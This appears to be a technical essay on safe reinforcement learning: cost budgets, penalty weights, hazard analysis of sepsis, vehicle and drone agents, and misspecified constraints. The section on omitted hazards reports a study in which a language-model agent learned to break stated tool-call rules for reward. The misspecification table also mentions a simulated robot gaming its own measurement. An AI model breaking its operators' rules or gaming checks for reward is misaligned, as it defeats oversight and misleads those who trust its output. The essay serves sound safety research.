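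A limit on the average does restrict rare events if it is small enough. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one unsafe step in an episode}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps in an episode}].$$

The budget of $8.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for a five-minute trip therefore guarantees that no more than one trip in 12,000 contains an intrusion, though it doesn't limit how severe that intrusion is. With a budget of 1 or 25, the inequality is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

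For the robot's near misses, a limit on the probability of any intrusion during a trip is close to what people care about. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies under constraints of this type in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions.

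Estimating a small probability can also take a lot of data. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, 8.8 million episodes per update are enough to keep the sampling error in the estimated probability within 0.001, with 95 per cent confidence at each update. Fewer may do in practice, and they acknowledge that their experiments did not meet all the theory's assumptions. But even an error of 0.001 is twelve times the warehouse's limit per trip. A chance constraint describes the goal better than an average does, but it doesn't remove the shortage of data.

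### The exchange rate inside a fixed penalty

A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward never states a tolerable rate of harm, but the penalty implies one. The agent gains by taking a risk whenever

$$\Delta R > w\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Delta R$ is the expected extra reward, $w$ is the penalty for the harmful event and $\Delta p$ is the added probability of that event.

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 60 bins an hour, earns one point for each, and loses 1,000 points if it hits somebody. Taking a blind corner at full speed saves two seconds, which is worth 1/30 of a point. The robot therefore scores higher by keeping its speed whenever this adds less than 1 in 30,000 to the chance of a collision. At 30 corners an hour, that can add up to one collision per 1,000 hours. Lowering this limit to one per million hours requires a penalty of a million points.

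The calculation is easy because this corner has a single known gain. A whole task contains many shortcuts with different gains and risks, so a designer usually has to test a penalty weight by training an agent with it. Under a budget, the training algorithm searches for this weight by adjusting the multiplier.

Knox and colleagues worked out the trade-offs implied by published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a successful trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher total than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. In the reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA, the car earns 1 point per metre, and a collision that does maximum damage subtracts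 0.00002 points. Crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 501 points, after a deduction of 2 for leaving the lane, while staying parked earns 0.

For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the success probability $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues took the case in which nothing blocks the car's view. A successful crossing, which they assume takes four seconds, totals 0.8. Crashing halfway totals −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit totals −1. This gives

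$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835.$$

Driving therefore earns more reward on average than waiting, even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. For crossings of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres.

The most cautious of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, allows one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints the crash total as −515.71, but the stated reward formula gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 kilometres.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

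These figures describe the worst driving that each reward scores above not driving at all, and a trained car may do much better. They depend on assumed route lengths and ignore discounting, but the gap is far too large for such details to explain. A designer can run the same check on a new penalty in a few minutes.

One defence of lenient penalties is that an agent penalised heavily for early crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept the problem but suggest other remedies, such as starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final penalty then reflects the harm of a collision, even if training had to start with a smaller penalty.

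They also suggest expressing every term of the reward in money. US government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If the robot gets one point for each delivered bin, and each bin earns the warehouse ten cents, the penalty for a fatal collision should be 116 million points, whereas a penalty of 1,000 points would value a life at $100.

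### Who decides what is tolerable?

Engineers can calculate a stopping distance and estimate how many intrusions injure somebody, but their training does not entitle them to decide that one injury per million hours is acceptable. The warehouse operator profits from faster deliveries, while the people in the aisles bear most of the risk. If the operator's engineers set the budget alone, they decide how much risk other people will face.

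Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with an interest in how a self-driving car behaves, and expect the right weights to differ by region. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves such a group. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, also ask whose values a learning system should follow, and argue that its developers must identify the users and other stakeholders, find out what those people consider acceptable, and distribute risks, costs and benefits fairly among them.

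Regulators and standards supply some of the numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death is generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

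Suppose that one robot injury in ten is fatal and that a worker spends 2,000 hours a year as the only person near one robot. At one injury per million hours, the worker's yearly risk of death is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times 2{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{-4},$$

or 1 in 5,000. That falls in the middle band, so meeting the budget would not be enough if a cheap change could make the robot safer still. A constrained learner has no such duty, because once the expected cost is below $d$, reducing it further earns nothing. A designer can add a small fixed penalty for costs below the budget, so that the learner still takes safety improvements that cost it almost no reward.

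The international standard IEC 61508 sets failure-rate targets for the equipment that keeps a machine safe, such as an automatic brake. It has four levels for functions that work continuously. The weakest requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the strictest fewer than one in 100 million. Engineers commonly choose the level based on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The hazard analysis already records much of this information, so it can also inform the budget for a learned policy.

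A stricter budget is not always safer. Bragg and Habli argue that over-protective costs can remove the benefit of using a learning system, and that under some conditions excessive constraints reduce overall safety. A system that is only allowed to do what its designers already consider safe might never discover a safer way to act. They give no measurements, but the driving filter described in the previous section is some evidence for their argument, since its sudden braking seems to have caused more collisions than it prevented.

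The same effect could occur on a larger scale in the warehouse. Suppose the robots injure one person per million hours and replace forklift trucks that injure three, preventing two injuries. If the budget is so tight that the robots mostly stand still, the forklifts will return and those injuries will happen again, though the robots' own safety record will look perfect. An operator who asks for a looser budget on these grounds should have to provide the forklift injury figures, and someone who does not profit from the deliveries should check them.

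## Has hazard analysis made a trained agent safer?

The warehouse robot and its injury rates are made up, but four studies have tried similar ideas on agents that researchers trained. Two of these agents recommend drug doses, one drives a simulated vehicle and one flies a simulated drone. In each case, checking the agent against a list of hazards revealed dangerous behaviour that its ordinary performance score did not show. Three of the teams also report an improvement after retraining, but the evidence that a hazard-based cost caused it is weak.

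### Sudden changes in a drug dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are unknown, so several groups have trained agents on hospital records to recommend doses.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted an agent of this type from earlier research. At each step it picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. It earns 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for signs of organ recovery.

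The analysis began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor proposes a dose, sees the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then applied SHARD's guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors. They listed six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, a wrong dose, a late dose, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They left out the guideword "early" because research on whether to give vasopressors sooner was still under way.

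The rest of the study concerns the sudden change in dose. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so the patient reacts quickly to any change. A sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. The team traced this hazard through the workflow to 19 possible causes, such as a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, and gaps in the agent's inputs or training objective.

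They wrote six requirements based on the causes that involve the agent. The main one, R0, is that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The other five, R1 to R5, cover the agent's inputs, reward, "cost function", training settings and choice of patients.

Jia and colleagues then tested the agent on the records of 2,160 patients that they had kept out of training. For each patient they found the largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next, and they counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

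| Policy | Patients with a sudden change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Original agent | 756 | 35% |
| Modified agent | 170 | 8% |

The original agent already met R1 to R5 on paper. For example, R3 requires an "appropriate" cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour. Jia and colleagues had counted the agent's standard training objective as meeting R3, although nothing in that objective concerned dose changes. They found the fault only when they measured the hazard itself.

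### What the modification changed

One of the team's two changes to the agent was to give it a new input, the change in dose from the previous step. The input works like the flag in the warehouse robot's rule about releasing the brake.

They also added a term to the "cost function", which in this study means the training loss, a measure of error that training tries to minimise. It is not the cost of a CMDP, and it has no budget. The agent uses a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and recommends the action with the highest estimate. The new loss is

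$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max\big(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}},\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The first term pulls each estimate towards a target calculated from the reward the agent received and the estimated value of the next state. The second discourages implausibly large estimates. The third term is new and uses $V_{\text{change}}$, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step. $\lambda_2$ sets how much a sudden change counts.

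The threshold leaves a loophole. The five vasopressor levels have median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from the lowest level to the highest changes the dose by 0.786 and counts as sudden, but a jump from the second level to the highest is only 5 per cent smaller, at 0.746, and does not count. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by recommending a small dose before each large increase, and the patient counts would not show it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same modification, plots the largest change for every patient and describes the new recommendations as much smoother, which is some evidence that the agent did not exploit the loophole.

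As printed, the new term also gives training no direction for changing $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The new term depends on $\theta$ only through the recommended dose, which changes only when a different action has the highest estimate. A tiny change in $\theta$ almost never causes that, so the term stays constant. The team's program may handle the term differently. If it doesn't, the improvement must have come from the new input or from chance differences between training runs. Training one agent with only the new input and another with only the new term would have helped to settle this, but neither paper reports such a test.

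### Is 8 per cent close to clinician practice?

The modified agent does not meet R0 on any ordinary reading of "close", though Jia and colleagues conclude that it does. The modification removed 84 per cent of the gap between the original agent and the clinicians, but the modified agent still makes a sudden change for almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did. The difference of 110 patients in 2,160 is far too large to be chance.

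This is hard to settle because R0 gives no number. The clinicians' own rate could have set a limit of 0.028 on the probability that a patient's treatment includes a sudden change, which would be a chance constraint of the kind described in the previous section. The modified agent's figure is 0.079. A hospital might accept a higher rate because a doctor reviews every recommendation, but the team's list of causes includes a doctor accepting a sharp change because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

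The modification also reduced the agent's expected benefit. Using a model of patients fitted to the records, the 2020 paper estimates a total reward of 7.16 for the clinicians, 10.9 for the original agent and 8.07 for the modified one. The modified agent thus lost about three-quarters of the original's estimated advantage over the clinicians. The model may have overestimated that advantage, since a fitted model is least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely chose.

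It is also unclear how much the hazard analysis contributed. The 2020 paper describes the same hazard, two changes and result for the modified agent, but it reports no hazard analysis and takes the danger of sudden changes from clinical practice. The team may have used SHARD first and written about it later. Still, an intensive care consultant could have named this hazard without guidewords. SHARD's clearer contribution is the other five hazards and the causes outside the agent, which the study did not test.

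### Four dangerous prescriptions

The best-known sepsis agent is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their measurements and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.99. The records are divided into four-hour steps, each of which keeps only the highest vasopressor dose given in that period.

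Jia and colleagues prepared their patient records in the same way, so their counts are a coarse measure of the hazard for a drug that acts within minutes. A "sudden" rise between two steps may have been a gradual increase over several hours, and a sharp drop and recovery within one step does not appear in the counts.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined the AI Clinician with a framework called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It links the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its learned part, and those requirements to evidence. The team did not report a guideword table. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two members of the team explain that Yan Jia noticed that the agent had no built-in rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on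 the team then chose examples, looking for too much or too little of each drug. They settled on four:

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid, although blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: the maximum vasopressor dose, although blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
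| C: no fluid, although blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: the maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little fluid.

Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for every such decision and retrained the agent. Out of 984,269 recorded decision points, the clinicians had made a hazardous decision at 21,489, the original agent recommended one at 20,079 and the retrained agent at 18,929. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than their total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios, or one of the figures may be a misprint.)

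The paper emphasises that the retrained agent made 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians. More than half of that difference existed before anyone added a penalty. Retraining removed 1,150 of 20,079 hazardous recommendations, just under 6 per cent.

Even this small change may have another cause. Komorowski and colleagues trained the original agent with policy iteration, which first estimates how patients move between states and then calculates the best policy. Festor and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from the recorded steps. They do not report retraining the original agent with Q-learning. Unless they did, the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the training method.

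### What 30 points means in lives

The team found the number 30 by trial and error, as the smallest round figure that did the job, or in their words "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". They did not say what it implies about the value of a life, but the terminal reward makes that easy to calculate. Survival is worth 200 points more than death. Leaving discounting aside, the agent gains by making a hazardous decision only if it raises the patient's chance of survival by more than

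$$\frac{30}{100 - (-100)} = 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points. Discounting raises this slightly for early decisions. The average patient's record is about 14 steps long, according to Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. At the start of such a record, survival is worth $200 \times 0.99^{14} \approx 174$ points more than death, and the threshold is about 17 percentage points.

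A 30-point penalty outweighs any gain in survival smaller than 15 percentage points. Few four-hour treatments could improve a patient's chances that much, so it is surprising that the retrained agent kept 94 per cent of the original's hazardous recommendations. A likely reason is that the agent's states do not identify exactly when the penalty applies. If it kept the original's 750 states, each state groups patients with somewhat different blood pressures. If one in ten patients in a state has pressure low enough for scenario A, the average penalty for withholding treatment is 3 points instead of 30, and a gain of 1.5 percentage points in survival would offset it. Adding blood pressure bands to the state might have prevented more hazardous recommendations than increasing the penalty.

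The penalty also accumulates. If a patient survives after seven hazardous decisions, the agent earns $100 - 7 \times 30 = -110$ points before discounting. If a patient dies after none, it earns −100. The agent therefore scores higher when a patient dies under approved treatment than when one survives after 28 hours of disapproved treatment. This is a problem if the disapproved decisions are sometimes right.

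Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably right, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have made some of them knowingly. After certain kinds of bleeding around the brain, for example, doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high, which counts as a hazard in scenario B. Untreated low blood pressure was more common in patients who were otherwise less ill, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. The records also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them.

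A table shows that doctors chose two of the scenarios more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the University of York's article calling the scenarios "unquestionably dangerous". Mistakes and overwork may explain many of those choices, but a rule that experts break in most of the cases it covers needs checking before anyone trains an agent on it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a later simulation study, an independent panel of intensive care specialists validated the scenarios. The study also notes that there is no agreed ground truth for this stage of sepsis treatment.

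### Did the penalty reduce the benefit to patients?

Festor and colleagues report that safety improved without a serious loss of performance. They estimate the value of the original agent's policy at 99.5 on the reward's scale, the retrained agent's at 90 and the clinicians' at 0. The retrained agent's score includes its penalties, so some drop was inevitable.

These estimates are hard to believe, however. Without discounting, a value of 99.5 means about 399 of every 400 patients survive, and a value of 0 means half die. The 2018 paper reports a 90-day mortality of 18.9 per cent for patients from the same database, which would give the clinicians a value of about 62 before discounting and a little over 50 after.

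No patient has ever followed the agent's advice throughout treatment, so researchers have to estimate the results from patients whose doctors happened to make similar decisions. Komorowski and colleagues (2019) accept that this is a very difficult problem, and write that one can infer little about who was right where the agent and the doctors disagree. A new safety rule changes the agent's advice in exactly those decisions where it and the doctors may disagree, so the claim that the penalty barely reduced the agent's performance is weakly supported.

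### A limit of twenty steps

The sepsis studies started with an existing agent. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) shows how hazard analysis could guide development from the beginning, using AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a simulated vehicle must deliver goods to a target before its energy runs out after 250 steps, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

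A HAZOP produced the limit for the zones: a total of around 20 steps or more inside them could put the goods at substantial risk. The paper does not show the HAZOP table, and it leaves open what makes the zones unsafe, suggesting radiation or magnetism as examples, so a reader cannot check the number 20. The team set three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the target before its energy runs out on at least 60 per cent of missions;
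- SR2: the vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones;
- SR3: the vehicle hits the obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of missions.

The wording of SR3 in the paper is garbled, but the tests make its meaning clear.

The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the target, and the formula subtracts a cost $c_t$ from it:

$$R_t = r_t - c_t, \qquad c_t = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{inside an unsafe zone} \\ -10 & \text{on hitting the obstacle.} \end{cases}$$

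Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the reward as printed would give the vehicle 10 points for crashing. Another mistake is in the formulas for model checking, which calculates how likely events are in a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. The paper defines value 2 as a collision and value 3 as reaching the target, then requires value 2 on at least 60 per cent of missions and value 3 on at most 10 per cent. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on most missions. The trained vehicle reached the target on about 60 per cent of missions and crashed on fewer than 8 per cent, so the mistakes are almost certainly in the text and not in the program.

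Even with the sign corrected, the cost has little to do with the HAZOP, which shaped the test but apparently not the numbers in the cost function. Each step in a zone adds the same 0.1 to the cost, and nothing happens at the limit of 20. The vehicle could not respond to the limit anyway, because its 48 inputs are sensor readings of the target, the zones and the obstacle, and do not include a count of the steps it has spent in zones. The paper also does not explain why one collision should add as much to the cost as 100 steps in a zone.

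The tests gave these results:

| Test | Reached the target | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking, based on 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

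Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle passed every test except the targeted one. But SR2 limits each mission to 20 steps in a zone, and they report only averages. An average of 15.94 would be possible even if three-quarters of the missions exceeded the limit, provided the rest avoided the zones completely. The true share is probably smaller, but there is reason to think it is not negligible. In the developers' test, about 32 per cent of missions neither reached the target nor hit the obstacle, so they must have run for all 250 steps, while successful missions took 89 on average. The longer missions had far more time to break the limit. Counting the missions that exceeded it would have given the true share.

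The result for SR1 is also uncertain. The requirement is a 60 per cent success rate, but with 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 63 per cent.

The targeted test is the most useful part of the study. A verification team wrote it without showing it to the developers. It placed the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle and revealed a weakness that 1,500 random missions had not. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the training and test plans, but they do not report retraining the vehicle. The study therefore shows a way to reject an unsafe policy, but not whether the same process would have produced a safer one.

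### A drone in the wind

In RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues adapt STPA to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They name four losses, including injury and damage to the drone, and three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle.

STPA normally examines one command at a time. A policy that learns the whole flight as a single task has no separate command for avoiding a tree, so the team divides the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and treats obstacle avoidance as if it were a command. The four standard questions then give four unsafe actions: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that is not there, reacts too late, or does not react strongly enough. This makes the analysis manageable,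 but the entries do not include a speed or distance at which a reaction comes too late, so a programmer could not turn them into costs as directly as the entries in the warehouse robot's brake table.

The experiments supply some of the missing detail. After 20 million training steps, the team flew the drone past a tree under different conditions, with 20 runs for each of the cases they plotted:

| Wind | Success rate |
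|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone got past the obstacle to the target on 90 per cent of runs. With one tree and no wind, it did so every time, but that perfect success rate doesn't reflect the fact that it came closer to the tree than the minimum of 0.25 metres.

Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it trained in, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s. At that speed it failed on 5 per cent of runs, and it breached the minimum distance even in still air. In STPA, such a breach is a hazard whether or not a collision follows. Twenty successful runs also provide little evidence about rare failures, since a drone that fails on 14 per cent of flights still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row.

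To score the drone's distance from obstacles, the team uses the formula

$$\text{Penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}},$$

where $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum distance and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the measured one. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, the score is −3 at 10 centimetres and −5 at contact. At 1 metre, however, it is +15. The formula makes sense only if the program applies it inside the minimum distance and uses zero elsewhere, which the paper does not state. Used without that condition in training, it would reward the drone for staying far from every tree, and the drone might never enter the forest.

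The team then added training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The paper leaves out the results for lack of space. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by the same team (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that success rose from 55 to 95 per cent after they introduced wind into training. If each figure comes from 20 runs, that is 11 successes before and 19 after, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

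According to the slides, the improvement came from the added wind, but the countermeasures also included an improved reward function. The slides do not separate the effects of the two changes, or compare the retrained drone with one that had the same amount of extra practice in still air. They also give no figures for the minimum distance after retraining, which the new penalty was meant to protect. According to the slides, the original drone maintained the minimum distance in still air, but the later paper reports that it did not. The result is decent evidence that practice in wind helps a drone fly in wind, but almost no evidence about the effect of the new penalty.

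### How strong is the evidence?

| Study | Before retraining | After retraining | Changes between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sudden dose change in 35% of patients | 8% | A new input and a new loss term |
| Festor and colleagues | 20,079 hazardous recommendations | 18,929 | A reward penalty, possibly a new learning method |
| Imrie and colleagues | 23.48 steps in zones in targeted trials | Not reported | None reported |
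| Senczyszyn and colleagues | 55% success in medium wind | 95% | Wind in training, extra training, possibly a new penalty |

The studies give good reason to use hazard analysis to decide what to measure. The original sepsis agent had the highest estimated reward of the three policies that Jia and colleagues compared, but it made sudden dose changes for a third of the patients. The drone with a perfect success rate flew too close to trees. The delivery vehicle passed its random tests but struggled near the obstacle. A team that looked only at the usual scores would have missed these problems, and adding a count of each hazard to an evaluation takes little work.

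The evidence that a cost derived from a hazard analysis makes the agent safer is much weaker. No study compared its method with what an equally skilled team would have done without a hazard analysis. An experienced doctor already knows that sudden dose changes are dangerous, and most drone engineers would think of wind anyway. In the vehicle study, the zones and the obstacle were standard features of the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, so the hazards were there before the HAZOP began.

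The teams also tested mainly for the hazards they had penalised, using their own definitions. Jia and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.75 in the loss and in the test, and Festor and colleagues counted the same four decisions that they had penalised. These results show that an agent can learn to avoid what its designers measure, which constrained learning had already shown. They don't show whether the agent became more dangerous in other ways. According to the 2020 paper, the modified sepsis agent recommended vasopressors 24 per cent of the time, down from 38 per cent. That may be an improvement, since the clinicians used them only 15 per cent of the time. But "no vasopressor administered" is on the team's list of hazards, and neither paper reports whether the agent now withholds the drug from patients who need it.

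None of the agents controlled a real machine or treated a patient. The sepsis studies used past records, in which the doctors' decisions, not the agent's, had affected each patient's condition. The other two used simulators. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Three of the four studies also involve researchers at the University of York, where SHARD and AMLAS originated. That is natural for a young field, and the researchers report many limitations in their own work, but people who did not develop the methods need to test them.

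All four teams put their safety terms into the reward or the training loss. None of them used the approach described in the previous three sections, which trains an agent with a separate cost for each hazard and a budget based on a tolerable rate of harm. The studies therefore do not show whether that approach works.

A better experiment would be feasible, at least in simulation. Several teams would receive the same agent, simulator and number of working days, and a randomly chosen half would do a hazard analysis before writing their cost functions. Every team would use the same learning algorithm and train several agents, to separate the effect of the cost functions from luck. People who had seen none of the cost functions would write the tests. For the sepsis agent, they could draw cases from hospitals' incident reports on vasopressors, as Shebl and colleagues did when they used incident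 reports to check an FMEA of antibiotics.

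## What happens when the constraints are wrong?

A constraint is misspecified if a system can satisfy it while the hazard it is meant to prevent still occurs, or if obeying it causes harm. Constraints go wrong in at least five ways. The table gives a warehouse example and a documented case of each, and shows which systems learned from a cost.

| Fault | In the warehouse | Documented case | Did the system learn from a cost? |
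|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard left out | No cost for a falling load | Uber test car, 2018 | No: engineers designed its braking rules |
| Poor proxy | A limit on average cost that allows a few terrible trips | Simulated robots, 2026 | Yes |
| Wrong threshold or assumption | A stopping distance calculated for the old speed limit | Cooling plants, 2022; Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Plants: no, but the agent learned to predict breaches of fixed limits. Boeing: no |
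| Measurement the agent can influence | A load that blocks the scanner, so the monitor reports an empty aisle | Simulated cleaning robot, 2026 | The agent gamed a reward, and its designer added a cost afterwards |
| Safety rule that creates a hazard | A cost for blocking an aisle, which makes the robot drive off after hitting somebody | Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | No: engineers designed the manoeuvre |

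The Uber, Cruise and Boeing cases show how a safety specification fails, but not how a learner responds to a faulty one. A learner could well do worse, because training favours any policy that earns extra reward while technically satisfying the constraint.

### A hazard left out

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software predicted where an object would go partly from an assumed goal, such as continuing along a lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, and could predict their path from their movement only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

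The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each switch it ignored her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

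STPA's question about commands that are not given could have exposed the omission. An analyst who asks when it is dangerous not to brake will write "when a person is in the road", and has no reason to add "at a crossing". Applying SHARD's guideword "incorrect" to the object's label leads the analyst to ask what the software does after it changes a label.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows how a learner behaves when its reward omits a requirement. Shen trained a small language model as an agent that completes computing jobs, partly by calling an external service. The instructions limited these calls, but the reward counted only completed work. In a quarter of the training tasks, breaking a stated rule could earn more reward than any permitted strategy. After 128 training updates, the agent gained reward by breaking a rule in 97.9 per cent of attempts on one task. Training on reward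 alone also increased the amount of real work the agent did, so an operator who checked only the output would have seen an improvement.

On 32 new tasks with different rules, the agent trained with a one-point penalty for any violation finished without a violation 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for the agent trained on reward alone. Both agents completed all the work. The instructions included the rules from the start, but the agent learned to follow them reliably only when breaking them lowered its score.

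A hazard can also drop out when a learner estimates its cost function from data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example with a budget of zero. A safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, while an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The data contain no example of the unsafe event, so the learned model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the learner scores them as

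$$\text{unsafe: } 1 - \lambda \times 0 = 1, \qquad \text{safe: } 0 - \lambda \times 0 = 0.$$

The learner chooses the unsafe action whatever the value of $\lambda$, so its policy never changes even as measurements of the real cost push $\lambda$ up without limit. If the model predicted the cost correctly, the unsafe action would score $1 - \lambda$, and the learner would abandon it as soon as $\lambda$ passed 1. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it shows why a stronger penalty can't make up for a hazard missing from the model.

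### A proxy that misses the harm

Average cost is a poor proxy when the harm comes from a few terrible trips. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this in trained agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the usual budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. They ran each agent for 100 episodes and calculated the average cost of the worst ten. Two sets of agents met the budget on average and still behaved unsafely:

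- Agents trained to drive to a goal with constrained policy optimization, a standard method, had an average cost of 19, but their worst episodes averaged 139.
- Agents trained to push a box with a multiplier method had an average cost of 8, but their worst episodes averaged 76.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, so one of the goal-driving agents may have exceeded the budget. The box-pushing agents almost certainly all met it, since a single run above 25 would be enough to raise the three-run average above 8. The worst tenth of their episodes contributed 7.6 to that average of 8, or 95 per cent of the cost.

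The box-pushing agents earned a reward of about zero, and the goal-driving agents earned 2.9 when other methods earned about 25, so these agents had not found a trick for earning more reward. The bad episodes remained because the budget limited only the average, and training could meet it without removing them.

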